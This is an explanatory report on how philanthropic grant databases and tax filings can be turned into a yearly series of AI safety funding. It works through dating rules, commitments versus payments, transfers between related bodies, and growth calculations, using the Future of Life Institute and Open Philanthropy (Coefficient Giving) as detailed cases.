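# Philanthropic grant databases as a time series of AI safety funding

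## What a grant record says and which dates it can carry

A public grants database is a funder's list of the grants it has made. Each entry, or grant record, typically gives the recipient, a line or two on the purpose, the amount, a date and a cause label, which is the funder's category for the grant (such as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"). Funders publish these lists so that applicants, other donors and critics can see what they support. People who study AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, also add up the relevant grants by year and treat the totals as a history of the field's growth.

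Grant databases are an appealing source for a time series because no statistical agency tracks spending on AI safety, and philanthropists have paid for much of the work done outside AI companies. Grants lists also already include dates and amounts. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders from the open grantmaking platform Manifund, takes its 2025 figure for the largest funder from that funder's public lists, filtered by year.

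Four funders keep the records that reach back furthest:

- The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, began an open programme of AI safety research grants in 2015.
- Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in the field and directs mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 and closed in August 2026, made mostly small grants to individuals and new organisations.
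- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, runs rounds in which evaluators recommend grants, for most of its history with the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

Newer funders direct large sums but publish less. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by the start of November 2026.

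### The dates of one grant

A grant record usually has room for one date. The grant itself has at least seven.

In an invented example, a research group applies in September 2024 for $900,000 to employ three people from 2025 through 2027. The funder's board approves the grant on 10 December. The two sides sign an agreement on 20 January 2025, and the group receives $500,000 in February. The group announces the grant on its website in March, and the funder adds it to its public list in July. The group receives the remaining $400,000 in February 2026. Because it couldn't hire anyone until spring 2025, it spends the last of the money in 2028.

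The commitment here is $900,000: the full sum the funder has agreed to give, whether or not it has paid. Each transfer to the recipient is a disbursement. An award-year total counts the whole commitment in the year of the award. A spread total divides a grant that covers several years over those years. The same grant then gives five different series, in thousands of dollars:

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
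|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year total, dated by approval | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Award-year total, dated by signature | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disbursements | 0 | 500 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread total | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Spending by the recipient | 0 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

Every row adds up to $900,000, and none is wrong. The first two follow the same rule but differ in what the funder means by "award", and a six-week gap spanning New Year is enough to move the whole sum into a different year. Which row to use depends on the question. Award-year totals show when funders decided to support AI safety, but they are a poor guide to how many researchers the field could employ in 2026, because the money that paid those researchers may be recorded under 2024.

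The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published recommendations totalling $64.58 million on 30 September, more than five months later. Manifund notes that the total had dropped to $63.13 million by 15 October, when the fund's page carried a warning that details might change again. Between those dates, the fund withdrew one recommendation to an individual, who had already received an earlier, faster grant from the same fund. The donors declined to pay the rest of the recommended sum, so the 30 September total includes money that will not be paid.

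Funders also announce grants before their databases list them. Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026, and the grant was still missing from its public database when Manifund last updated its digest, on 1 November. This delay, the publication lag, and back-dated entries (grants added late but dated to an earlier period) make a list understate grantmaking in the most recent years. Sometimes the recipient announces a grant before the funder does. On 1 November 2026 the forecasting company Manifold Markets said that the funders on Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint funding rounds, had decided to grant it $275,000. Lightcone Commons had not yet published results for the round.

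### Announced, approved and paid: the OpenAI Foundation

Every stage of the OpenAI Foundation's first large programme fell in 2025, so a compiler would record that year whether they dated the money by promise, application, decision or award. The Associated Press (2025) reported that OpenAI promised $50 million to nonprofits in July, took applications in September, and said in early December that it would award $40.5 million to more than 200 of them before the year ended. The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 puts its grants for the year at about $41 million, also to more than 200 organisations, according to a *New York Times* report of 1 December 2026 quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The filing became public only eleven months after the year ended.

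The programme then repeated the sequence. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced that applications would reopen on 15 June 2026, with a new commitment of $50 million, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 recipients on 1 October. These grants go to community organisations, arts groups and local newsrooms, so Manifund records the Foundation's AI safety giving for 2025 as zero.

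The sums grew much larger in 2026, and the announced, approved and paid totals differed. *Inside Philanthropy*, a trade publication, reported on 29 September 2026 that the Foundation had announced seven commitments totalling $815 million, approved grant agreements worth over $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. By these figures, which Manifund relays, the Foundation had paid out a little under a quarter of what it had announced. The announced total was also probably ahead of the approved one, whereas in the invented example the funder approves a grant before anyone hears of it.

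Any of the three figures is defensible as the Foundation's total giving up to that date, and the highest is about four times the lowest. The Foundation's own goal of $1 billion within a year favours the higher end, because according to *Inside Philanthropy* it counts approved agreements, not cash. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the preceding eight months and paid several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Such a gap is normal for a fast-growing funder, which makes new commitments faster than old ones fall due, and it will narrow as instalments come due.

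These totals cover all of the OpenAI Foundation's programmes, including work on curing diseases and on jobs and the economy, so none of them measures AI safety funding. The Foundation's AI resilience programme includes the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and cyber threats. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was working to finalise more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. This is the closest available figure for AI safety funding, but without a list of recipients, outsiders cannot date the grants or check what the figure includes.

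### What tax returns add

Tax returns seem useful here because they require funders to report payments separately from promises. A US private foundation, typically a charity funded by one family or company, files an annual return called Form 990-PF. In the definitions published with its *SOI Tax Stats*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) describes the item "contributions, gifts, and grants paid" as the total paid to individuals or charitable organisations during the year, as reported on the return's expense statement. A separate schedule lists individual grants under two headings, paid during the year and approved for future payment, so in principle one return shows both disbursements and outstanding commitments.

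A grant on the "paid" line of a foundation's expense statement may not have been sent yet. Column (a) of the statement follows the foundation's own books, while column (d) records disbursements for charitable purposes. A 2004 checklist for foundation officers from the Forum of Regional Associations of Grantmakers includes checking that column (a) agrees with the financial statements and that column (d) uses the cash method, which counts money only when it moves. Most large foundations keep their books on the accrual method, which counts an expense when the obligation arises, so column (a) can include grants that have been promised but not sent. Customers of the filing service Tax990 evidently ran into this, because its help pages explain why amounts approved for future payment still appear among the year's expenses.

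If the invented grant came from a private foundation with accrual books, and the promise became binding when it was signed in January 2025, the 2025 return would show $900,000 in column (a) and $500,000 in column (d). The schedule would split the grant into $500,000 paid and $400,000 approved for future payment. The 2026 return would show nothing in column (a) and $400,000 in column (d). Adding up column (a) over the years gives something close to an award-year total, while adding up column (d) gives disbursements. Adding column (a) to the "future payment" schedule counts $400,000 twice.

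The date on which a funder records a grant as an expense also depends on whether the grant is conditional. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules for US companies and nonprofits, clarified the treatment of conditional promises in a 2018 update on contributions received and contributions made. Under its test, a promise is conditional if the agreement sets a barrier the recipient must overcome, such as a measurable result or matching money from other donors, and gives the funder the right to reclaim what it has paid, or to stop paying, if the recipient fails. A funder records an unconditional promise as an expense immediately, even if the cash goes out over several years (it discounts distant payments to their present value). It records a conditional promise only once the recipient has met the condition or the funder has waived it.

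A restriction limits how the recipient may use the money, as in "Spend this on interpretability research", and does not delay the expense. A condition can delay it, as in "We pay the second instalment if you have hired a third researcher". If the invented grant had carried that hiring condition, and the group had met it early in 2026, column (a) would show $500,000 for 2025 and $400,000 for 2026, while the funder's public list could correctly still show $900,000 under a single date. Matching terms are a common condition in AI safety funding. Jaan Tallinn's tentative $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round, for instance, depended on another $10 million from other funders.

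The larger problem with Form 990-PF is that many funders don't file it. Public charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, file Form 990 instead. Individuals who give directly file no public return. Grants made through a donor-advised fund, an account that a donor opens at a sponsoring charity, appear on the sponsor's return with nothing to link them to individual donors. Tax returns are useful for checking a funder's own list of grants where both exist, but they aren't enough on their own to build a history of AI safety funding.

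### Growth rates, added dollars and prices

After settling on a rule and a date, a compiler still has to decide how to express growth. Percentage growth is usually a better measure than added dollars. Manifund moved about $6 million in 2025 and expects to give $8 million in 2026. The extra $2 million is a third of its 2025 giving, but it would be only half a percent of the $409 million that the same digest lists for Coefficient Giving in 2025.

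The growth rate is the later total divided by the earlier one, minus one. Over n years, the compound annual rate is (later total ÷ earlier total)^(1/n) − 1. A field whose funding doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year whether it starts from $5 million or $500 million, and its funding forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Growth rates also have an advantage over dollar increases when data are this incomplete. If the lists include 60% of all funding every year, the dollar increase they show is 40% too small, but the growth rate is right because the 60% cancels out of the ratio. If coverage changes, the growth rate is wrong too. Suppose true funding rises from $100 million to $120 million while coverage falls from 60% to 50%. The lists then show $60 million in both years, and so no growth, although funding grew by 20%.

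The two totals must also measure the same thing. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $7.6 million in grants on its Form 990 for 2024, so the $41 million for 2025 is a more than fivefold rise. For 2026, the $1 billion in commitments approved by early December is about 24 times the 2025 awards, but the nearly $200 million in cash paid by late September is only about five times the cash paid in 2025, if the Foundation paid out all of its 2025 awards by the end of that year. Both multiples start from a small base, so it is best to give the dollar figures beside them.

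Amounts in grant lists are in nominal dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. Over one or two years of rapid growth, inflation hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about dates, but over a decade it does. US consumer prices rose by about 32% between 2015 and 2024, so a tenfold nominal rise in that period is about a 7.6-fold rise in purchasing power, and the annual growth rate falls from 29% to 25%. The correction matters most where nominal growth is slow. Average US consumer prices rose by 8% in 2022, so a funder that gave the same number of dollars in 2022 as in 2021 cut its giving by about 7% in real terms. Comparisons between funders within a single year need no adjustment.

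Consumer prices are a rough guide to what a grant buys. Most of the money goes on salaries and some on computing, and pay for people with machine learning skills may not follow general inflation. Dividing the grant by the cost of a researcher in the year the recipient spends the money gives a better estimate of how many researchers it can support, but that year is rarely the one given in the grant record.

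## The Future of Life Institute's grants, 2015 to 2025

The oldest of the four records belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which both raises money and grants it. A gift to the institute may reach people working on AI safety years later, or pay for something else. Two gifts dominate the institute's history. The entrepreneur Elon Musk promised it $10 million in January 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens valued at about $665 million in 2021.

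### Musk's $10 million and the first round

Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million after it held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced the gift on 22 January and called it a pledge. The *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* set a first deadline of 1 March, and nearly 300 teams applied. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced the 37 teams that the reviewers had recommended on 1 July. The institute planned to award them about $7 million over three years, with most projects starting by September.

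Only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for this round. Open Philanthropy, then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why. Its staff had read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. The institute also had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project drew only on the first year's money, so the institute could hardly allocate the full $6 million unless every project lasted three years. Open Philanthropy's grant let the institute fund shorter projects as well.

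The $11 million in the headline of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* combines Musk's entire $10 million gift with Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,186,000. The institute awarded $7 million to researchers and kept the remaining $4 million for whichever research areas later looked most promising. Someone compiling a figure for 2015 can therefore find $10 million, $11 million and $7 million in announcements of the same programme. The $7 million already includes Open Philanthropy's grant, so adding the two would count $1,186,000 twice.

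Even the $7 million figure is slightly uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives a first-round total of $6.5 million for 37 researchers, while the institute's *Grantmaking work* lists 34 grants. The amounts announced in July were recommendations, so some awards may have been reduced or never made, but the institute doesn't explain the difference.

The exact award date hardly matters, because every possible date is in 2015. Open Philanthropy told the institute in about May that it planned to recommend at least $1 million, the institute announced the winners in July, and Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the contribution to August. The length of the grants matters much more. If every project had lasted three years from September 2015, spreading $7.2 million evenly would put $0.8 million in 2015, $2.4 million in each of 2016 and 2017, and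 $1.6 million in 2018. Some projects were shorter, however. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310 for one year of work starting in September, so two thirds of the grant period fell in 2016.

The institute's tax filings are much closer to the spread total than to the award-year total. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the filings, the institute spent $1.7 million in total in 2015, then $2.7 million, $2.0 million and $3.0 million in the next three years. It reported only $2.1 million in contributions for 2015, and $10.4 million from all donors over the four years. That fits a pledge paid in instalments, although these totals don't show how much came from Musk.

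### What Buterin's tokens were worth

Buterin's 2021 gift consisted of shiba inu tokens, a "meme coin" whose price depends almost entirely on how many people want to trade it. Charities record donated assets at fair value when they receive them, which for a traded token usually means the number of tokens multiplied by the market price. That price comes from trades far smaller than the gift, and selling a very large holding pushes the price down. Unless the market rises in the meantime, the charity will receive less than the recorded value.

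InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million. The institute's filing for 2021 reports $670.5 million in contributions from all donors and a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. If that whole loss came from the tokens, about $542 million of the gift was left. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 report a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022. If the institute was still holding tokens then, the gift may have fetched as little as $391 million, but if it had already sold them and reinvested the proceeds, the 2022 loss doesn't affect the amount the gift fetched.

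MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) reports that the institute cashed out roughly $500 million, which is within that range, whereas Buterin had expected $10 million to $25 million. The $1 billion in the title is at least 40 times what he expected. A chart that uses any of these figures should give the valuation date and label each figure as market value or sale proceeds.

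### The grants and fellowships it paid for

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls the gift unconditional and describes part of it as an endowment, so Buterin's tokens, unlike Musk's pledge, came without a schedule of grants. In June 2021 the institute announced a $25 million programme of grants to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Its podcast described the programme as funding for AI existential safety over several years. The institute had ended 2020 with net assets of less than $2.4 million, so its earlier reserves could not have paid for the programme.

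Since 2021, the institute has also offered technical AI safety fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. The PhD fellowships, named after Buterin, cover five years of tuition and fees, according to the funding directory Granted AI. They also provide a $10,000 research fund and, at universities in the US, UK and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. The stipend and research fund total $210,000 per student over five years. Manifund reports that the institute paused the PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 to reassess it.

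Some of Buterin's gift went to other causes. In 2022 the institute launched a $3 million programme of research on the effects of nuclear war. It received only $21,898 in new contributions that year, so the gift almost certainly paid for the programme.

### Transfers that look like grants

The institute's accounts for 2022 record $372.7 million in "grants to charitable organizations", and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million that year. Its public list for 2022 has five grants, with another ten under the nuclear war programme. A time series based on the accounts would therefore show a large spike in grantmaking that researchers would not have noticed at the time.

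Much of the money probably went to related organisations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an online funder profile, lists a $162.6 million grant to establish the Lightcone Foundation and dates it to 2025. That date must be wrong, because the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list a total of $26.7 million in grants that year. The institute gave away enough to cover the Lightcone grant only in 2022. The nonprofit database Cause IQ shows that another related organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, received $25.0 million in contributions in 2022, but it doesn't name the donor. If both sums came from the institute in 2022, they account for about half of its grants that year, and the recipients of the other $185 million remain unidentified.

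Money has since flowed the other way, with the Lightcone Foundation (separate from the Lightcone Commons platform) giving the institute $45.2 million in 2025, almost all of its income. The institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board.

The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in earlier years. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 show $21.1 million in contributions, all but $86,620 of it as investments. Yet the institute's own summary of its finances lists $85,000 in income from individual and new donors and says that its endowment covered the rest of its spending. The most likely explanation is that a related body held the endowment and the institute recorded withdrawals from it as new contributions. In 2023, the institute similarly received $4.25 million in investments and $624,714 in other contributions. InfluenceWatch gives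 the second figure as the institute's income.

If this reading is right, a dollar from Buterin can appear four times: as a contribution in 2021, a grant to a related body in 2022, a contribution from that body in 2025 and a grant to an outside organisation later that year. Only the last entry is new money for someone working on the institute's causes. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines donation records, draws separately on the institute's grants list, its Form 990 filings and the Lightcone Foundation's filings. Anyone adding up those sources has to remove the transfers between the two bodies first.

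### Grants by year

The table below compares the institute's income and spending with its public list of grants, in millions of dollars. The income and spending figures come from its tax filings and accounts. A dash means the sources give no separate figure for grants.

| Year | Contributions received | All spending | Grants to organisations | Public grants list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 1.7 | – | 34 grants; about $7 million announced |
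| 2016 | 3.3 | 2.7 | – | No round |
| 2017 | 2.3 | 2.0 | – | No round |
| 2018 | 2.7 | 3.0 | – | 10 grants |
| 2019 | 2.4 | 1.3 | – | No round |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | No round |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | – | 3 grants |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 5 grants, plus 10 on nuclear war |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 16 grants |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 6 grants (partial list) |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 8 grants, $7.08 million (partial list) |

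Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, based on tax filings, reports 12 grants totalling $13.9 million from 2019 through 2021. The institute spent less than $1.8 million in total in 2019 and 2020 combined, so the missing figure for 2021 is at least $12.1 million.

The definition of a grant changed too. The institute's earlier statement for 2023 listed $9.86 million in grants, but the audited accounts list $9.20 million. The difference matches, to within a dollar, a separate line of $657,760 for "contracts and awards". Counting contracts and awards as grants also explains why the institute's website lists grants as 49% of its spending in 2024, when the audited figure works out at 42%.

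For 2025, the gap between the list and the accounts is much wider. Manifund totals the eight listed grants at $7.08 million, which is 26% of the $26.7 million in the accounts. The largest are $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, $1.95 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $1 million for the media company HITRECORD. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* is openly a selection of grants to institutions, and the institute lists those made through its calls for proposals elsewhere. The $80,300 award in the institute's *Formation Research* (2025), for example, is smaller than any grant in the main list. The institute's *2024 Grants* is also a selection, and notes that the institute joined a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that year, so a compiler has to check for overlap with that fund's records.

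The difference isn't due to unpaid commitments. The institute generally records an unconditional grant when it notifies the recipient, and it owed only $43,000 on recorded grants at the end of 2025, so it had paid nearly all of them.

The institute's published dates can also differ from the dates of its awards. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) gives an "amount recommended" and only one date, 17 July 2026, when the institute published the record. Sorting grants by that date would put the $1.95 million in 2026, although the institute awarded it in 2025. The institute's *Archives* lists the 2015 programme under 7 June, about three weeks before the review panel met to choose the winners.

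### Growth depends on which figure goes in

A series that counts gifts when donors announce them has $10 million from Musk in 2015 and $665.8 million from Buterin in 2021, a compound growth rate of about 101% a year. It then drops almost to zero in 2022. The 2021 entry would also be larger than the $409 million that Manifund lists for Coefficient Giving in 2025, so it would dominate any chart of the whole field.

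The grants the institute has announced or listed total about $7 million for 2015 and $7.08 million for 2025, a fall of roughly a quarter in purchasing power, but the 2025 list leaves out most of its grants. The 2025 accounts show $26.7 million, which implies growth of about 14% a year from the first round. However, that total covers all of the institute's causes, and the growth rate compares two unusually large years. Ending the comparison a year earlier, at $7.3 million, would give growth close to zero.

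The record supports 2015 as the start of large, open grant rounds for AI safety. Open Philanthropy described that year's round as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. The next round came in 2018, probably using some of the money held back from Musk's gift, and yearly lists began only in 2021. These rounds are better shown as separate events than joined by a growth line. The audited figures for 2023 to 2025 are the most complete totals, but they include grants outside AI safety. The $372.7 million for 2022 should be left out until someone separates the transfers from the grants to outside organisations.

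## Open Philanthropy's grants database, 2015 to 2026

One of Open Philanthropy's first AI grants was the $1,186,000 it added to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. It has made AI grants every year since, so its public record is longer and more regular than the institute's. Adding up the grants by year is still not straightforward, because the funder sometimes enters several grants as one or changes amounts years after the award, and in November 2025 it replaced its single database with a separate list for each area of its work.

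### What each row contains

DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the file that the funder used to offer for download, has five fields: grant, organisation name, focus area (the funder's cause label), amount and date. In Open Philanthropy's online version, one row, titled "GovAI — General Support (February 2025)", listed a grant of $2,995,207 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

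Good Ventures keeps a parallel record, its *Grants Database*, which gives a month and year under the heading "Date of Award". This is precise enough for an award-year total. The two records largely list the same grants, so adding them together would count most of the money twice, but one can fill gaps in the other. For example, Open Philanthropy at one point listed no amount for a University of Texas at Austin grant for research on AI safety and computational complexity. Good Ventures lists it as $1,650,000, awarded in May 2025.

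Neither record has a field for how long a grant lasts. Open Philanthropy gave the length in the short description on each grant's page, in phrases such as "over three years". According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it wrote pages for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025 and then stopped. The fields are therefore enough to total grants by the year they were awarded, but spreading each grant over the years it covers requires its description, which most grants since mid-2025 don't have.

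The old database covered contracts and investments as well as grants, so its totals include slightly more than grantmaking. The funder converted grants in other currencies to dollars only once, so later exchange rates don't change the recorded amounts. For example, Open Philanthropy put a £1,256,600 grant to the London organisation Arcadia Impact at about $1,635,580 "at the time of conversion".

### Which grants appear, and how many share a row

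Coefficient Giving says its lists contain the "vast majority of grants" each fund has made, and that entries typically appear "within a few months of making the grant". It leaves out a few grants because publishing them could endanger recipients, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Sometimes it waits for the recipient to announce the grant first.

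The earlier policy was similar. In *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy promised to publish "almost all of our grants" and made the same kinds of exception, such as for grantees working on contentious political issues whose opponents might use the information. It also mentioned delays from a backlog of unwritten pages. From 2023 Open Philanthropy left most individuals' names out of its grant pages and removed some from older ones, though it kept the amounts and focus areas. This doesn't affect yearly totals, but it makes it harder to match the same person's grants across funders.

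Both policies allow one entry to cover a group of similar grants. Each year's class of PhD students on the Open Phil AI Fellowship is a single row, listed at $2.3 million for 2020 and $1 million for 2021. *AI Funding for Individuals Work and Study Support* is one entry of $113,372 for an unstated number of people.

Open Philanthropy doesn't group grants consistently, even for one recipient. A single February 2025 row for GovAI covers "two grants totaling $2,995,207", according to the description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. For November 2024, Open Philanthropy listed GovAI's general support as two rows with the same title, one of $400,000 and one of $600,000, so a script that removes duplicate titles would drop one. Keeping every row preserves the dollar totals, but the number of rows only approximates the number of grants.

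### Amounts that change after the award

The funder also edits old rows. In 2022 it awarded a grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, for work on aligning language models. A copy of the database from before April 2024 lists the grant at $30,000. The current figure is $40,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* reproduces the funder's note that it updated the amount in April 2024. The row still has its 2022 date, so totals by award year count the extra $10,000 in 2022.

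A grant's description doesn't always match its updated amount. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* describes three grants totalling $408,971, but lists an amount of about $444,000 after an update in September 2025. Edits can also lower the listed amount. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* records a reduction for $700 returned to the funder in September 2020.

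These edits are tiny beside yearly totals in the tens or hundreds of millions, but larger revisions do happen. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for one of the funder's lists, the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund infers that the funder moves some grants to other dates or categories as well as adding new ones. A total cited from this record therefore needs an access date.

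### From one database to a list for each fund

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, its programmes became funds that outside donors can join. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that each fund now has its own set of grants "rather than sharing one centralized database". Most AI grants are in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which covers technical safety research, governance and policy, and training and support for people entering the field.

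Anyone repeating an older analysis first has to find the data again. Foerster ran into this problem with a website that combines several funders' public records. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced the site in February, and a reader noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although the page for the farm animal welfare fund listed newer ones. Foerster fixed the problem the same day. Before the fix, a chart drawn from the site would have shown the funder's giving stopping in autumn 2025.

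The new funds also don't match the old cause labels. Open Philanthropy had a separate programme, GCR Capacity Building, that trained people and supported communities working on global catastrophic risks. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, a staff member's post, says its work is now split between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The AI fund therefore includes some grants that an older analysis would have left out of its AI total.

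In its *Grants Database*, Good Ventures files a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". It gives the same label to $6.65 million for AI field-building at the research organisation FAR.AI. A search for "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in the older records would miss both grants, which total about $32 million.

Outside donors also complicate the comparison. Before the change, Open Philanthropy excluded from its database the grants made by a pooled fund against lead poisoning. It listed Good Ventures' $20 million contribution to that fund, but not the more than $80 million from other donors. Every area is now a fund, so a fund's total may include money from several donors, while the older totals were mostly Good Ventures' money.

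Even the old database had inconsistent labels. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis written for a job trial at the research group Epoch, found 107 grants labeled as AI on the website but only three in the downloadable file. The analysis relied on the website.

### Totals by year of award

The table combines award-year totals read under the old label and the new fund, in millions of dollars.

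| Award year | Total | Rows | Category | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | about 218 | – | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | By January 2025 |
| 2022 | 72.3 | 47 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Before April 2024 |
| 2023 | about 46 | – | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | By January 2025 |
| 2025 | 324.3 | 189 | Navigating Transformative AI Fund | October 2026 |
| 2026 so far | 240.6 | 75 | Navigating Transformative AI Fund | October 2026 |

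The last two rows are Manifund's. The 2022 total is the sum of the 47 rows labeled AI in the copy from before April 2024. The 2023 figure comes from an outside count of the old database, last revised in January 2025, which put the funder's total AI safety grants at about $336 million. In that count, 2024 is still in the future, so the total probably ends with 2023. Subtracting 2022 and 2023 leaves about $218 million for 2015 to 2021, or roughly $31 million a year.

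The table omits 2024 because grants are published late, which makes early totals for that year unreliable. The later totals aren't final either. For instance, the funder reports $351 million in commitments for 2025.

Yearly totals varied widely from 2015 to 2021. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the seven totals, adjusted to 2020 dollars, and found an average rise of $9.34 million a year. The correlation between year and total was 0.65, with a p-value of 0.11, meaning that if there were no trend, a line at least this steep would still appear about one time in nine. These figures imply that the totals had a standard deviation of about $31 million, which is as large as the average yearly total. The calculation is 9.34 × 2.16 ÷ 0.65, where 2.16 is the standard deviation of seven consecutive years.

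The rise since then is too large for such swings to explain. The fund's 2025 total nearly equals everything in the earlier count. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 570 grants in the fund's history, and the 264 rows for 2025 and 2026 are close to half of that.

The growth rate is much less certain, because the category changed between 2022 and 2025. Without adjusting for this change, the increase from $72.3 million to $324.3 million is 65% a year. One way to account for it is to compare wider categories that include capacity-building work in both years. In the 2022 data, the closest label for that work appears to be "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", which covers recruiting and supporting people concerned with the long-run future. BlueDot's general support had that label in 2022.

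| Category | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label, then AI fund | 72.3 | 324.3 | 65% |
| AI and community-growth labels, then both funds | 144.7 | 409.3 | 41% |

The community-growth label came to $72.5 million in 2022, slightly more than the AI label. Including it doubles the 2022 total, while adding the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund raises the 2025 total by only about a quarter. The wider comparison is fairer because moving a grant between the two funds doesn't affect it, but it covers more than AI safety. It is also imperfect because the second fund pays for work on several risks that may have had other labels in 2022. The 65% figure probably overstates the growth in AI grants by some margin. The wider figure understates that growth if the AI share of capacity-building work rose between the two years, as seems likely.

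### A few large grants make up most of the money

The outside count gives a median AI grant of about $257,000 and a mean of $1.67 million. The mean is 6.5 times the median because a few very large grants raise it.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of grant size follows a bell curve, describes this pattern reasonably well. After a reader suggested trying logarithms, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* reported tests that clearly rejected a normal distribution for grant sizes but not a lognormal one. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of grant size. A mean-to-median ratio of 6.5 gives a σ of about 1.9. With that value, about one grant in six is larger than the mean, and the largest tenth account for about three quarters of the money.

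The actual grants for 2022 come close to this. The largest five of the 47 rows, about a tenth, hold 67% of the total, while the smallest 23 together hold less than 4%. The three largest were:

- $14.5 million for AI alignment projects working with deep learning systems
- $13.3 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study trends in AI and their effects
- $10.7 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation

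The first made up 20% of the year's total, and the three together made up 53%. But the first row has no named recipient and its title refers to "projects", so it is almost certainly a group of grants. The three largest grants to single organisations, which include the $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety in place of that row, made up 40%.

Grouping makes some grants look larger than they were. Repeated awards to one organisation make its funding look smaller, so the money is more concentrated by recipient than the list of grants suggests. For example, the two databases list six rows for GovAI from November 2024 through June 2025, worth $8.2 million in total, and none is above $3 million.

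One or two large entries can also reverse the direction of a yearly comparison. The total fell by about $26 million from 2022 to 2023, but the two largest entries for 2022 add up to $27.7 million, and without them the total would have risen slightly. The largest grant of 2023 was at least 15% of that year's total, because Epoch received $6.9 million.

The mean in 2025 was $1.72 million per row, close to the $1.67 million in the earlier count. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found no clear trend in grant size in its earlier data. The growth up to 2025 therefore came mostly from more grants rather than bigger ones, although changes in grouping could account for part of it. The 2026 mean so far is $3.2 million, nearly twice the 2025 figure, but it may fall as smaller grants are added.

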